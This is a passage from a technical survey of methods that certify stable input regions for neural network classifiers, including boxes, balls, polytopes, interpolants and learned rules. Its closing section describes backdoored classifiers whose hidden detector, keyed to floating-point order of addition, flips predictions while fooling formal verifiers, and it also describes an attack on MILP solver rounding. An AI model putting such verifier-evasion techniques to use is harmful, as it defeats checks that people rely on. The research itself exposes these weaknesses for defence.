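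Liu and colleagues compared their boxes with balls certified by the same bounds. Because a box has hundreds of dimensions, they reported the geometric mean of the tolerances instead of the volume. On a digit classifier with three hidden layers of 300 units and pixel values from −1 to 1, the mean tolerance was 0.0350, against 0.0309 for the ball. This 13% gain multiplies the volume by about 10^42 because there are 784 pixels. Volume ratios between high-dimensional boxes therefore make the improvement seem far larger than the change in any one pixel's tolerance.

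The gain was much larger after adversarial training. For the same architecture, the ball's radius was 0.0507 and the box's mean tolerance was 0.1404. For a classifier of house numbers in street photographs, the box's mean tolerance was 3.3 times the ball's radius after ordinary training and 5.2 times after adversarial training. In one digit image, the adversarially trained network tolerated changes of up to 0.4 in some pixels, although its training used perturbations of at most 0.1. Liu and colleagues conclude that adversarially trained networks rely on fewer features.

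The boxes also had similar shapes across images. For each pair of test images, Liu and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between the two lists of tolerances, which is 1 when one list is a multiple of the other. The average was 0.977 for an ordinary network and 0.996 for an adversarially trained one. Unrelated random lists of this length would score about 0.75. Liu and colleagues suggest using the common shape as a starting point for new images.

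### MaRVeL: a search guided by the weakest points

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen's MaRVeL, introduced in *Maximal Robust Neural Network Specifications via Oracle guided Numerical Optimization*, replaces the relaxed bounds with a more accurate MILP verifier. It also lets a feature's lower and upper tolerances differ, and measures the box's size by the sum of its side lengths.

A MILP verifier doesn't supply a gradient with respect to the sides of the box. It does find the inputs in the box with the lowest margin, which Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen call the weakest points. Computing the margin's gradient at those points takes only an ordinary forward and backward pass through the network. MaRVeL starts with a box that contains only the original input and then repeats these steps:

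1. DeepPoly, a fast verifier based on linear bounds, rules out the rival classes that can't win anywhere in the box.
2. For each remaining rival, the MILP solver finds the weakest points and their margins.
3. If every margin is positive, MaRVeL records the box as proved. It then moves the sides outwards to increase the size and shifts them away from the weakest points.
4. If a weakest point is a counterexample, MaRVeL goes back to the last proved box and fixes the sides that had moved far enough to let the counterexample in.

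Suppose MaRVeL has proved the example network robust on the box where both inputs lie between −0.2 and 0.2. The lowest margin, 0.6, occurs along the right-hand edge, where the margin falls by 2 for each unit increase in x1. The size term pushes all four sides outwards equally, while the margin term pushes the left and right sides to the left. With the default weights, for each unit the top and bottom move out, the left side moves out by 2.4 and the right side moves in by 0.4. Repeated steps therefore stretch the box leftwards and bring its right side back towards the input, as in the a = 0 box with the largest area.

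Fixing the sides that admit a counterexample prunes the search. Suppose the last proved box has limits of 0.1 on the right and 0.88 at the top, and the next candidate has limits of 0.11 and 0.9. At the corner (0.11, 0.9), score B is 1.01, so that point is a counterexample. Fixing either side at its proved limit would exclude it. MaRVeL fixes both, although the top could still have moved to just under 0.9 if only the right side had been fixed.

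Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen chose this stricter rule because counterexamples cluster. If MaRVeL removes only one, the next candidate box usually contains another one nearby. With a one-hour limit, less strict rules produced boxes whose average side length was at most 80% of that under the stricter rule.

They prove that the final box is maximal under four conditions: MaRVeL fixes as few sides as possible, the steps are small, the verifier is exact, and the search runs until every side is fixed. The version they tested doesn't meet all of these. Besides using the stricter rule, it encodes at most 200 units per layer exactly, uses linear bounds for the rest, and stops each MILP after 100 seconds. These shortcuts can make the box smaller, but every box MaRVeL returns is still certified.

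### How much larger the boxes are

On a problem with two inputs and ten classes, Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen could find the best box by grid search. The average side length of MaRVeL's boxes was 93% of the optimum, compared with at most 26% for Liu and colleagues' method and a later version of it with asymmetric tolerances. MaRVeL took 12.1 seconds on average and the earlier methods took 7.8.

For real data, the table compares average side lengths over 50 inputs per network, with a one-hour limit.

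| Data | Hidden units | Largest ball, MILP verifier | Box, MaRVeL | Box, Liu and colleagues' method | Time, MaRVeL | Time, Liu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF malware | 100 | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.16 | 42 min | 0.1 min |
| Digits | 100 | 0.073 | 0.196 | 0.026 | 42 min | 0.5 min |
| Digits | 200 | 0.068 | 0.10 | 0.022 | 33 min | 3.1 min |
| Clothing | 500 | 0.028 | 0.037 | 0.014 | 22 min | 0.9 min |
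| CIFAR-10 photographs | 800 | 0.015 | 0.047 | 0.007 | 21 min | 2.8 min |

Much of the improvement over the earlier method comes from the verifier. On the smaller digit network, the largest ball the MILP verifier proved robust was 2.8 times as wide as the earlier method's box. Giving each pixel its own limit then made the average side another 2.7 times as long. On the clothing network, separate limits lengthened the average side by only about 30%.

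Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen report that MaRVeL's boxes were about five times as wide as those of the earlier methods on average and took about 20 times as long to compute. Stopping at the first counterexample cut the average time from 34 minutes to 8 but made the boxes smaller. On convolutional networks with up to 4,368 units, the gain over the ball varied widely. The average side rose from 0.007 to 0.041 on digits, but only from 0.009 to 0.011 on one clothing network.

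A box can have a large average side length even if one feature's tolerance is zero, as the example network shows. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether MaRVeL's boxes contain the balls they are compared with. Since both proofs hold, a user who needs protection against small changes in every direction should keep the ball's certificate as well.

The choice of verifier also affects which pixels seem important to the network. Liu and colleagues interpret a large tolerance as a sign that a pixel matters little to the prediction. When Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen averaged each pixel's tolerance over 50 images, the largest tolerances from earlier methods were in the background, whereas some of the largest from MaRVeL were on the digit or garment. Some of the pattern found with the earlier methods may therefore come from loose bounds.

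### Explanations: each feature fixed or free

Verified explanations use a simpler kind of box, in which each feature is either fixed at its original value or free to move by up to ε. The fixed features are called the explanation because they guarantee the prediction however the free features vary within ε. An explanation is minimal if freeing any one of its features would allow the prediction to change, and minimum if no valid explanation has fewer features. A minimal explanation gives a box that is maximal among boxes of this kind.

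On the example network at (0, 0) with ε = 0.8, x2 can be free if x1 is fixed, because score B is then at most 0.8. If x1 is free, B can reach 1.6, so the explanation is x1 alone. The resulting box could be larger, because x1 could also rise by any amount below 0.2 while x2 moves by up to 0.8.

At (−0.6, 0) with ε = 0.9, either feature can be free on its own, but not both. The algorithm frees whichever it tries first, and the other becomes the explanation. With more features, the order in which it tries them can also change how many features the explanation contains.

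VeriX, an earlier tool, tries the features one at a time. It asks a verifier whether the prediction is stable when the current feature moves together with all those already free. If the proof succeeds, the feature stays free, and otherwise VeriX fixes it. An image with 784 pixels needs 784 such queries. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations*, present VeriX+, which shortens this search and finds smaller explanations:

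- **Order.** VeriX+ moves each feature alone within ε and computes a lower bound on the predicted class's score. It tries to free the features with the highest bounds first, because they seem to affect the prediction least.
- **Batches.** It asks about half of the features at once. If the proof succeeds, they all become free, and otherwise it splits the half again. This gives the same explanation as trying them one by one.
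- **Rival classes.** It checks the highest-scoring rivals first, because they are the most likely to overtake the predicted class, and one failure settles the query.

Batches help most when many features can be free. With eight features, VeriX+ needs 2 queries if all can be free and 11 if none can, while VeriX needs 8 either way.

The table shows the average number of pixels in the explanation and the time per image for convolutional networks, with Marabou as the verifier. The averages exclude images where every pixel can be free.

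| Data | ε | VeriX: pixels | VeriX: time | VeriX+: pixels | VeriX+: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 5% | 105.7 | 439 s | 100.8 | 42 s |
| Traffic signs | 1% | 569.0 | 1,898 s | 355.8 | 251 s |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 1% | 664.8 | 1,617 s | 553.5 | 371 s |

On digits, most of the speedup comes from batches, which cut the time from 399 to 46 seconds without the new order. The new order matters most for traffic signs, where it made the explanation 38% smaller. VeriX+ can also use QuickXplain, an older algorithm that tries the second half of a batch when the first half fails. QuickXplain gives slightly smaller explanations but usually takes longer.

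The size of an explanation can also help distinguish kinds of input. Wu, Li and colleagues gave a digit classifier cropped photographs and traffic signs converted to greyscale. A randomly chosen photograph had a larger explanation than a randomly chosen digit 93% of the time, and a traffic sign did 98% of the time. The classifier's confidence separated digits from the other images less well.

For text, the free features are numerical representations of words, called embeddings. On film reviews, VeriX+ reduced the average explanation from 20 words or word fragments to 15. The guarantee covers small changes to the embeddings of words outside the explanation, but not necessarily replacing those words with different ones. As *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025) points out, a ball around one sentence's embedding may not contain any other valid sentence.

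### Faster explanations and undecided features

Consecutive queries in this search differ by only a few features. FaVeX, the tool from *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, therefore reuses the cases from the previous proof, as warm-starting does between radii. It also starts each search for a counterexample from the previous near-miss and changes only the newly added features. FaVeX stops using batches once a query about a single feature fails, and then tries the remaining features one at a time.

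The table shows how each change affects the mean time per image on networks with two hidden layers of 50 units. All the searches use the same verifier and feature order, and their explanations are almost exactly the same size.

| Search | Traffic signs, ε = 0.1 | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 |
|---|---|---|
| One feature at a time | 688 s | 468 s |
| Batches | 477 s | 198 s |
| Batches, reusing cases | 275 s | 111 s |
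| Batches, reusing cases and near-misses | 55 s | 25 s |
| FaVeX | 30 s | 14 s |

FaVeX also orders features by a lower bound on the margin instead of the predicted class's score, since a rival class's score can rise too. On the CIFAR-10 network in the table, this order gave an average explanation of 204 pixels, compared with 223 for the VeriX+ order. On digits, the VeriX+ order was better, with 77 pixels against 83.

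On a network with about 230,000 ReLU units, the main obstacle is queries that time out. The usual method fixes a feature whenever the verifier can't prove that it can be free. With a limit of 60 seconds per query, this method took about four hours per digit image and fixed 452 of the 784 pixels on average, but found no counterexamples. The resulting box is certified but not proven to be maximal, because any of the fixed pixels might have been safe to free.

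FaVeX can instead keep undecided features free in later queries. Each query then covers a larger region, so counterexamples are easier to find. On the same network, this took about 74 minutes per image and left an average of 457 pixels outside the proved set. FaVeX found counterexamples for an average of 207 pixels and left 249 undecided. These averages cover only three images.

A counterexample found this way may depend on changes to the undecided pixels. It doesn't prove that adding the pixel in question to the certified box would be unsafe, because the box keeps the undecided pixels fixed. The 207 pixels are better candidates than the undecided ones for what drives the prediction, but the box might still be able to grow along some of them.

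## Filling the stable set with balls, polytopes and logical formulas

A box has sides parallel to the axes, so it fits badly against a slanting boundary. In the square where both inputs of the example network lie between −1 and 1, the stable set has area 2.75, and the largest stable box has area 2. Researchers have tried to cover more of the stable set by combining many balls, by building polytopes with slanting sides, and by extracting a region from a solver's UNSAT proof.

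### Moving a ball to a better centre

Chehade and colleagues built two search algorithms in LEVIS. LEVIS-α looks for one large ball and moves its centre away from the boundary in rounds:

1. A MILP solver finds the counterexample nearest to the current centre. Its distance is the radius of the largest stable ball there.
2. The solver finds the nearest counterexample in the opposite direction, and then in both directions along lines at right angles to the first.
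3. The average of all these points becomes the new centre.

The rounds end when the radius stops changing. The method needs a bounded set, but the example network's stable set is unbounded to the left, so suppose every input outside the square counts as a counterexample. From (0, 0), the solver can find the four points (1/2, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Their average is (−1/8, 0), where the radius is larger than at (0, 0).

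| Round | Centre | Radius | Share of the stable area in the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 0.500 | 36% |
| 1 | (−0.125, 0) | 0.563 | 46% |
| 2 | (−0.281, 0) | 0.641 | 60% |
| 3 | (−0.320, 0) | 0.660 | 63% |
| Limit | (−1/3, 0) | 2/3 | 65% |

The final ball touches the slanting edge at one corner, (1/3, 2/3), and the left side of the square at its opposite corner, (−1, −2/3). Chehade and colleagues prove that the search converges to a ball that touches the boundary at two nearly opposite points. Such a ball isn't always the largest in the set, but it is in this example.

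The final ball may not contain the input the user asked about. For example, a search from (0.45, 0) ends at the same ball, which reaches only as far as x1 = 1/3. Averaging can also fail when the set isn't convex. In an L-shaped set, the average of the boundary points can fall in the missing corner. The centre is then itself a counterexample, so the radius is zero. Chehade and colleagues recommend LEVIS-α for small, bounded sets.

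The method was tested on a network with three inputs and three outputs that approximates power flow in a standard test grid. An input is acceptable if the outputs stay below a limit. Around one fixed input, the exact ℓ∞ radius was 16.24, while a bound from Lipschitz constants certified only 4.52. Moving the centre gave radii three to nine times as large as those of the fixed-centre and Lipschitz methods. With three inputs, tripling the radius multiplies the volume by 27.

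### Collecting many balls

LEVIS-β keeps every ball it finds. To place the next one, it picks a direction, finds the nearest counterexample in that direction, and moves to a point just inside the surface of the current ball. If an earlier ball already covers that point, the algorithm moves halfway towards the counterexample, and repeats this until it reaches a point outside every existing ball. Every point before the nearest counterexample is stable, so the new centre is stable.

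If LEVIS-β starts at (0, 0) on the example network and searches left, up and down, it finds new balls centred at about (−0.75, 0), (0, 0.75) and (0, −0.75), with radii of about 0.25, 0.13 and 0.13. Together with the first ball, they cover an area of 1.38. This is half of the stable area in the square, and less than the single ball from LEVIS-α covers.

More balls would cover more of the stable set, but each square touches a slanting edge only at a corner, so any finite number of squares leaves gaps along it. Chehade and colleagues describe LEVIS-β as capturing the entire space, but on this network it could only come close to doing so.

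When a ball is very small, LEVIS-β jumps to a randomly chosen acceptable input. This lets it reach separate regions that have the right label but lie outside the connected stable set.

The main obstacle for images is the number of balls needed. Covering a cube twice as wide as the ball takes four balls when there are two inputs and 2^784 when there are 784. On a digit classifier, most of the balls had a radius below 0.07. On the power-flow network, the smaller balls lay further from the starting input, near the boundary. Chehade and colleagues plot the distributions of the radii and centres, but these plots don't show what share of the set the balls cover.

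### A faster solver with a weaker guarantee

For the power-flow networks, which have fewer than 100 units, LEVIS solves each MILP exactly. For images, it replaces each ReLU's binary variable with two non-negative numbers, much as Li and colleagues' *E-Globe* does, and runs a local optimiser. It then solves a small MILP with binary variables only for the units where both numbers are zero.

The optimiser in *E-Globe* only has to supply an upper bound, whereas LEVIS uses the distance to the counterexample its optimiser finds as the radius of a ball that is meant to be safe. If the optimiser misses a closer counterexample, the ball is too large.

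This can happen in the example network. At (0, −0.6), where the true radius is 0.2, a local optimiser could miss the nearest counterexample and settle on (0.5, −0.3), which is 0.5 away. Both units are active there, and no nearby counterexample is closer to the input. No unit has both numbers at zero, so the small MILP has no alternatives to search, and LEVIS would report a radius of 0.5.

Chehade and colleagues state that the solution is globally optimal provided the units keep the activation states that the optimiser found. In their tests on image networks with 894 units, the gap to the true optimum was at most 0.004. The fast solver took 1.3 seconds per digit image instead of 10.5, and 6.0 seconds per CIFAR-10 photograph instead of 17.5, which are speedups of 7.8 and 2.9 times. In the abstract in the conference proceedings, they claim speedups of up to 17 times. A user who needs a proof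 could pass each finished ball to a complete verifier.

### Polytopes from linear bounds

PREMAP, by Zhang and colleagues, looks for all the inputs in a chosen box that receive a given label, even if they form separate regions. It uses the same kind of linear bounds as α,β-CROWN, but keeps the part of the region where the lower bound on the margin is positive instead of needing the bound to be positive throughout.

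For each rival class, PREMAP computes a linear lower bound on the predicted class's lead over that rival. The inputs in the box where all these bounds are positive form a polytope in which the label is certain. Linear upper bounds on the leads give a second polytope that contains the whole stable set within the box.

On the example network, PREMAP's first attempt finds no part of the stable set. Both z1 and z2 range from −2 to 2 in the square, so the lower bound on the margin is −1 − x1, which isn't positive anywhere in the square. PREMAP then splits the region, either on a ReLU unit or by halving the range of an input feature, and bounds each part separately.

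| Splits | Polytopes | Area proved | Share of the stable area |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| At x1 = 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 36% |
| On h1 | 2 | 1.33 | 48% |
| On h1 and h2 | 4 | 2.75 | 100% |

With h1 inactive, the bound on the margin is (x2 − x1)/2, which gives a wedge of area 1. With h1 active, the bound is −(3·x1 + x2)/2, which adds a triangle of area 1/3. After the second split, the network is linear on each part, so the bounds are exact and the four polytopes fill the stable set.

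A network of practical size has far too many units for this, so the order of the splits matters. PREMAP always splits the part where the polytope misses the most volume of the true set, as estimated from random samples. It splits on the input feature whose halving increases the estimated volume most, or on the ReLU unit that divides the part most evenly. It also adjusts the slopes of the lines that bound each ReLU to increase the polytope's volume, whereas α,β-CROWN adjusts them to raise the minimum margin. The samples only guide these choices, so every polytope lies inside the true set even if the samples are misleading, and the user can stop at any time with a valid result.

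Zhang and colleagues measure success by the coverage ratio, the volume of the polytopes divided by the volume of the true set. They estimate the true volume from random samples, so the ratio is also an estimate, although the polytopes are proven to lie inside the set. The table compares PREMAP, which stopped at 90% coverage, with an exact method that lists every piece.

| Task | Exact: polytopes | Exact: time | PREMAP: polytopes | PREMAP: time | PREMAP: coverage |
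|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking, two inputs | 13 | 3,175 s | 4 | 1.1 s | 94.5% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 131 | 6,363 s | 15 | 10.8 s | 90.8% |

Most of the exact method's computation seems to go to the last tenth of the set, though PREMAP's GPU-friendly algorithm explains some of the speed difference.

The number of polytopes grows with the size of the region. One test of PREMAP used a controller with two layers of 256 units in a simulated task called Dubinsrejoin. When one velocity could vary between −0.1 and 0.1, PREMAP needed 211 polytopes and 183 seconds to cover 75% of the set. When the range was three times as wide, it needed 677 polytopes and 590 seconds.

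Halving features works well in these tasks because they have few inputs. For images, PREMAP splits on ReLU units, as Marabou does for networks with many inputs, so the number of possible splits depends on how many units are undecided, not directly on the number of pixels. Zhang and colleagues report that adding β values, which α,β-CROWN also uses to account for each split, improved precision by up to 58.6% on average on a digit task.

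The polytopes also show how much of a region has a given label, which a yes-or-no robustness query can't. After the split on h1, PREMAP would have proved that label A covers at least a third of the square in the example network, where the true share is 69%. Zhang and colleagues prove that this procedure is complete with ReLU splits, because splitting every unit gives the exact set.

### Reading a region off an UNSAT proof

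LEVIS and PREMAP both build a region and enlarge it. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik et al., 2025) instead starts from a proof the solver has already found. Fixing the input at x0 and requiring a different class makes an SMT solver return UNSAT, since the network gives only one answer at x0. The proof usually doesn't need every feature to have exactly its original value, so it can be used to identify other inputs for which it also holds.

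A Craig interpolant extracts this information. Take two formulas, P and Q, that can't both hold. An interpolant is a formula I with three properties:

- P implies I.
- I and Q can't both hold.
- I uses only variables that occur in both P and Q.

Here P fixes each feature at its value in x0, and Q describes the network, the allowed input ranges and a change of class. The only variables they share are the input features, so the interpolant is a condition on the inputs alone. It holds at x0 because P implies it. Because the interpolant contradicts Q, no allowed input that satisfies it can have a different class from x0.

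For the example network, P is x1 = 0 and x2 = 0, and Q contains the equations of the network and h1 + h2 ≥ 1. A proof can go through the four activation patterns. With neither unit active, Q contradicts itself. In each of the others, Q requires something that P rules out:

- With only h1 active, Q requires x1 + x2 ≥ 1, but P makes the sum 0.
- With only h2 active, Q requires x1 − x2 ≥ 1, but P makes the difference 0.
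- With both active, Q requires 2·x1 ≥ 1, but P makes it 0.

An interpolation algorithm has to choose a limit for each sum between the value P gives and the value Q requires. Three of the algorithms Labbaf and colleagues use differ mainly in this choice. The "strong" one takes the limit from P, the "weak" one takes it from Q, and the "mid" one goes halfway. A weaker formula rules out fewer inputs, so it describes a larger region.

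| Algorithm | Interpolant | Area in the square | Share of the stable area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | x1 + x2 ≤ 0, x1 − x2 ≤ 0 and x1 ≤ 0 | 1.00 | 36% |
| Mid | x1 + x2 ≤ 1/2, x1 − x2 ≤ 1/2 and x1 ≤ 1/4 | 1.94 | 70% |
| Weak | x1 + x2 < 1, x1 − x2 < 1 and x1 < 1/2 | 2.75 | 100% |

Because the network is so simple, the weak interpolant is the exact stable set, including the part that extends to the left without limit. In general, each inequality is a flat cut that separates x0 from some of the counterexamples. A region formed by such cuts is convex, so they lose part of any stable set that isn't. Different proofs also lead to different cuts. Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues, in *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, call these algorithms "blind" because they have no information about the network and give the user little control over the region's shape.

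The paper's example shows how much volume slanting cuts can add. A network with three inputs between 0 and 4 assigns class 1 to the point (1, 1, 3). Fixing x1 and x3 guarantees this class for any x2, but the resulting region is a line with no volume. A box with x1 at least 1 and x3 at least 3 has volume 12, and the region defined by the formula x1 + x3 ≥ 4 has volume 32. Class 1 occupies about 58 of the 64 units of volume, so the box covers 21% of it and the formula 55%. However, (1, 1, 3) lies on the edge of both regions, so neither guarantees the class if x3 decreases slightly.

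### How interpolants compare with boxes

Labbaf and colleagues tested their tool, SpEXplAIn, on a network with 50 hidden units that predicts the risk of a heart attack from 13 medical measurements. They computed a region for each of 303 patients. The table compares the weak interpolant with boxes they found by querying Marabou repeatedly, with a limit on the number of attempts. The last column counts the features that can vary within the region.

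| Region | Solver calls | Mean time | Inequalities | Features with room to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 40.4 | 0.53 s | 9.3 | 79% |
| Interpolant from the patient's data | 1 | 0.04 s | 51 | 100% |
| Interpolant from the box | 1 | 2.53 s | 63.5 | 100% |

Labbaf and colleagues compared the box with the first interpolant for each patient and found that neither contained the other. An interpolant that starts from a box always contains that box, so a user with a certified box can enlarge it this way without losing any of it.

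The formulas are hard for a person to read. Labbaf and colleagues shorten them by removing inequalities that the proof doesn't need, which also enlarges the region or leaves it unchanged. For the strong algorithm, this cut the average number of inequalities from 51 to 3.8 but raised the time from 0.04 to 17 seconds. On the larger networks, removing every unnecessary inequality exceeded the time limit of two hours per dataset. Users can also let only two features vary, such as age and blood pressure, and plot the resulting two-dimensional region against the network's actual decision boundary.

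On a digit classifier with 784 inputs and 200 hidden units, one interpolant took about 10 seconds. In a separate test, digit images grew from 10 × 10 to 50 × 50 pixels while the network kept two hidden layers of 50 units. SpEXplAIn's time stayed fairly stable, while the time for VeriX, which makes one query per pixel, rose steeply. As the number of hidden layers rose from one to four, however, the time grew more for SpEXplAIn than for VeriX, probably because SpEXplAIn's solver has no techniques designed for neural networks. Proving that the original point has only one class is easy for the solver because the inputs are fixed, but tracing the proof through many layers is hard.

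### How much of the set an interpolant covers

Leopardi, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Logical Explanations of Classifying Neural Networks*, use geometric methods to make such regions easier to understand. One method estimates a region's volume by sampling random inputs and counting how many fall inside. For the heart-attack network, they found that the weak interpolant covered 0.35% of the input space on average, the mid one 0.034% and the strong one 0.0008%.

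These are shares of all possible inputs, not of the inputs with the same label. If a class filled half of the space, the weak interpolant would cover 0.7% of that class, compared with 100% on the example network. But in 13 dimensions, a region can have a small volume even if it is wide along every feature. A box that spans 65% of each feature's range has only 0.37% of the total volume. When Leopardi and colleagues let two features vary and fixed the other 11, the weak interpolant covered 49% of the resulting square on average. This figure would be more useful to a doctor who wants to know how far two measurements could change together, but it doesn't account for changes in the other 11.

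### Rules learned from activations

*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) starts from data, whereas interpolants, polytopes and balls all come from the network's equations. The tool runs the network on many inputs, records the outputs of the units in one layer, and trains a decision tree to predict the network's answer from them. Each path through the tree that leads to a single answer becomes a rule, such as "if unit 3 is active and unit 7 is inactive, the class is 5". The rule describes a region of inputs, which may be in several separate pieces and need not be centred on a particular input.

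On the example network, the rule that both units are inactive covers 36% of the stable area in the square. Rules can also set limits on the units' values, and the rule that h1 and h2 are both below 1/2 covers 73%. But a tree learns its limits from examples, so if no training input has values between 0.5 and 0.6, it could set both limits at 0.6. That rule is false, because (0.55, 0) satisfies it and belongs to class B.

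Prophecy therefore passes its rules to Marabou. For each input feature and each unit in the chosen layer, Prophecy takes the lowest and highest values among the training inputs that match the rule. Marabou then searches for a counterexample within these limits. If the proof fails, Prophecy tries again with the layer's values fixed at those of a single input, and finally with that input alone, for which the proof is trivial.

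Gopinath and colleagues tried this on a digit classifier with two convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. A rule for the digit 5, with 12 limits on units in the last layer, matched 4,332 training images, or 81% of those the network correctly classified as a 5. Marabou proved the rule in 15 seconds. A rule for the digit 2, based on which units were active in the layer before, matched only 16% of the images correctly classified as a 2. In 20 minutes, Marabou ruled out six of the nine other digits and timed out on the other three.

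The 81% is a share of images, so it can't be compared with PREMAP's coverage ratio, which is a share of volume. The share of images may matter more to a user, because most of the volume of a 784-dimensional cube consists of images that look like noise. The proof holds only within the limits taken from the training images. On held-out images, the rule for 5 matched 78% of the correctly classified 5s, but the proof doesn't cover any of those images that have a pixel or a unit outside the limits.

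Prophecy can learn rules for networks that no solver could handle, but those rules are only statistical. Gopinath and colleagues took 263,168 activations per image from CLIP, a large model that matches images with captions, and learned rules for when it classifies cars and trucks correctly. Learning took 81 seconds. The rule for correct answers had no exceptions among the training images, but only 67% of the held-out images that matched it were correctly classified. The reported figures imply that CLIP classified 100 of the 149 held-out images correctly, also 67%, so the rule did no better than assuming every answer was correct.

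## Whether a proved bound holds for the network that is deployed

The proofs behind the balls, boxes and polytopes described so far apply to a network that computes with exact real numbers, but a deployed network rounds as it computes. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity show that this rounding can invalidate a proof, and that an attacker can exploit it to change a network's behaviour completely.

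### Why the order of addition matters

Networks often run in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits. From 2^24 (16,777,216) upwards, it can't represent every whole number, and the next one after 2^24 is 2^24 + 2. Adding 1 to 2^24 therefore gives 2^24 again. As a result:

- 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, computed from left to right, is 0.
- 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 is 1.
- In 64-bit arithmetic, the first sum is also 1.

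The order in which a computer adds the terms of a weighted sum depends on the hardware, the software library and how many inputs it processes together. With parallel processing, the order can vary from run to run.

Careful verifiers account for their own rounding by computing an interval for each sum, rounding the lower limit down and the upper limit up, so the interval always contains the exact result. But it may not contain the deployed network's result, because the network may add the terms in a different order. If a verifier adds 1 + 1 + 2^24 from left to right, every step is exact and the interval contains only 2^24 + 2. A deployed network that starts from 2^24 rounds away each 1 and gets 2^24. A verifier that used exact arithmetic would miss this result too, because the exact sum is 2^24 + 2.

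Szász and colleagues prove that the interval contains the deployed network's result if the verifier uses the same precision, rounding and order of operations as that network. If the order is unknown, the verifier has to find the one that gives the lowest result, and simple rules such as adding the largest numbers first don't always find it. They suspect that finding this order is NP-hard.

With ordinary weights, rounding errors are tiny. On the example network at ε = 0.4, the margin never falls below 0.2, while 32-bit rounding changes the scores by roughly one ten-millionth, so the deployed network is also stable in that ball. Rounding is more likely to matter near the edge of the stable set. For example, a 32-bit computer stores the input 0.49999999 as 0.5, where the two scores tie.

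### Networks built to mislead a verifier

Szász and colleagues tested real verifiers on the digit classifier with 4,804 ReLU units that MIPVerify had checked on all 10,000 MNIST test images. They added a backdoor containing a detector unit, whose output depends on how the computer adds its weights and not on the image. If the detector gives the wrong value, other added units change the predicted class. The classifier's accuracy is 98.11% with the backdoor off and 0.11% with it on.

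One detector responds to precision and three respond to the order of addition. The hardest of these three adds 512 ones, then 2^24, then −2^24, which gives 512. If 2^24 is added first, rounding removes all the ones and the result is 0, which turns the backdoor on. The 64-bit version uses 2^53 instead of 2^24.

Szász and colleagues ran the order-based networks in eight environments, combining two software libraries, a CPU or a GPU, and batches of one or ten images. They then tried to certify 100 images with eight verifiers in ten configurations. They counted a verifier as detecting the backdoor if it certified none of the images.

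| Detector | Environments that turned the backdoor on | Configurations that caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | those with the targeted precision | 0 of 10 |
| Order, easy | 5 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
| Order, medium | 1 of 8 | 4 of 10 |
| Order, hard | 0 of 8 | 0 of 10 |

The verifiers included MIPVerify, DeepPoly and β-CROWN, on which α,β-CROWN builds. With the easy detector, the network's accuracy in one library on a GPU was 98.11% when it classified ten images at a time and 0.11% when it classified one at a time. Szász and colleagues attribute the successes on the medium detector to luck, because those verifiers aren't guaranteed to cover every order of operations.

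The hard detector never turned on in the tested environments, so the verifiers' failure with this detector involves an order of operations that is possible but that nobody observed. The attack also requires someone to tamper with the weights, so the results matter most to users who verify a network from a supplier they don't trust. The evidence for untampered networks is more limited, although Szász and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Shanmugavelu and colleagues that produced adversarial inputs just by changing the order of operations.

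Szász and colleagues expect that a practical repaired verifier will have to make strong assumptions about the deployment environment, though they don't offer one. If the environment always adds numbers in the same order, bound propagation can follow that order with the same precision and rounding, and the proof then holds for the deployed network. But the proof would apply only to that environment, so even a new batch size could require a new proof. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, in which rounding errors have a known limit.

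### Checking integer arithmetic bit by bit

Many phones and embedded devices already use fixed-point arithmetic. Quantisation converts a network's weights and values into short integers, often 8 bits long, with some bits reserved for the fractional part. If the integers that hold the sums have enough bits, addition is exact and its order doesn't matter. Quantisation still rounds the weights once, and the network still rounds the result of each weighted sum.

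This rounding can enlarge or shrink the stable set. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2019), in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, give a network with seven units whose weights need only one fractional bit. They run it with one, two and three fractional bits, and the three-bit version gives the same values as exact arithmetic. The table shows whether the prediction is stable on each of two intervals.

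| Inputs | 1 bit | 2 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 ± 1 | stable | changes | stable |
| 4.5 ± 2 | changes | stable | changes |

A proof for the exact network would therefore not hold for the two-bit version on the first interval, and a counterexample for the exact network would not carry over to it on the second interval. Adding bits doesn't steadily increase or decrease robustness, so each version needs its own proof. A binary search for the stable radius still works for any one version.

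Giacobbe and colleagues verify the quantised network directly with an SMT solver for bit-vectors, which are strings of bits of fixed length. For each unit, the constraints describe what the hardware does:

1. Multiply the inputs by the integer weights and add the products.
2. Shift the sum to the right, which drops the extra fractional bits.
3. Add the bias, a constant for that unit.
4. Replace negative results with 0 and results above a cap with the cap.

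A sum of 784 products of 8-bit numbers needs 26 bits to prevent overflow. The solver has to handle all these bits, and the way the formula groups the additions affects how hard it is to solve. Giacobbe and colleagues add the products in pairs, then add the resulting sums in pairs, and so on, instead of adding one product at a time to a running total.

They tested this on a digit classifier with 890 units, using 6 to 10 bits. With paired additions, the solver found every attack within 16 hours, with a median of 3 hours 41 minutes. With a running total, it timed out on every instance above 6 bits. These times are from 2019, but they show how much solving time the extra precision adds, since MIPVerify had taken only seconds per image on the larger classifier described above.

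Giacobbe and colleagues also ran Reluplex on the exact version of the network and compared the results with those for the quantised ones. The results differed more often as the number of bits fell. They also found that the network needs more bits to stay acceptably robust than its ordinary accuracy suggests.

### Proofs that another program can check

Verifiers can also be wrong about the network as computed in exact arithmetic. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues built a network that exploits rounding errors inside MILP solvers. When Szász and colleagues repeated that attack, three of the verifiers they tested, including MIPVerify, certified images that should have been rejected.

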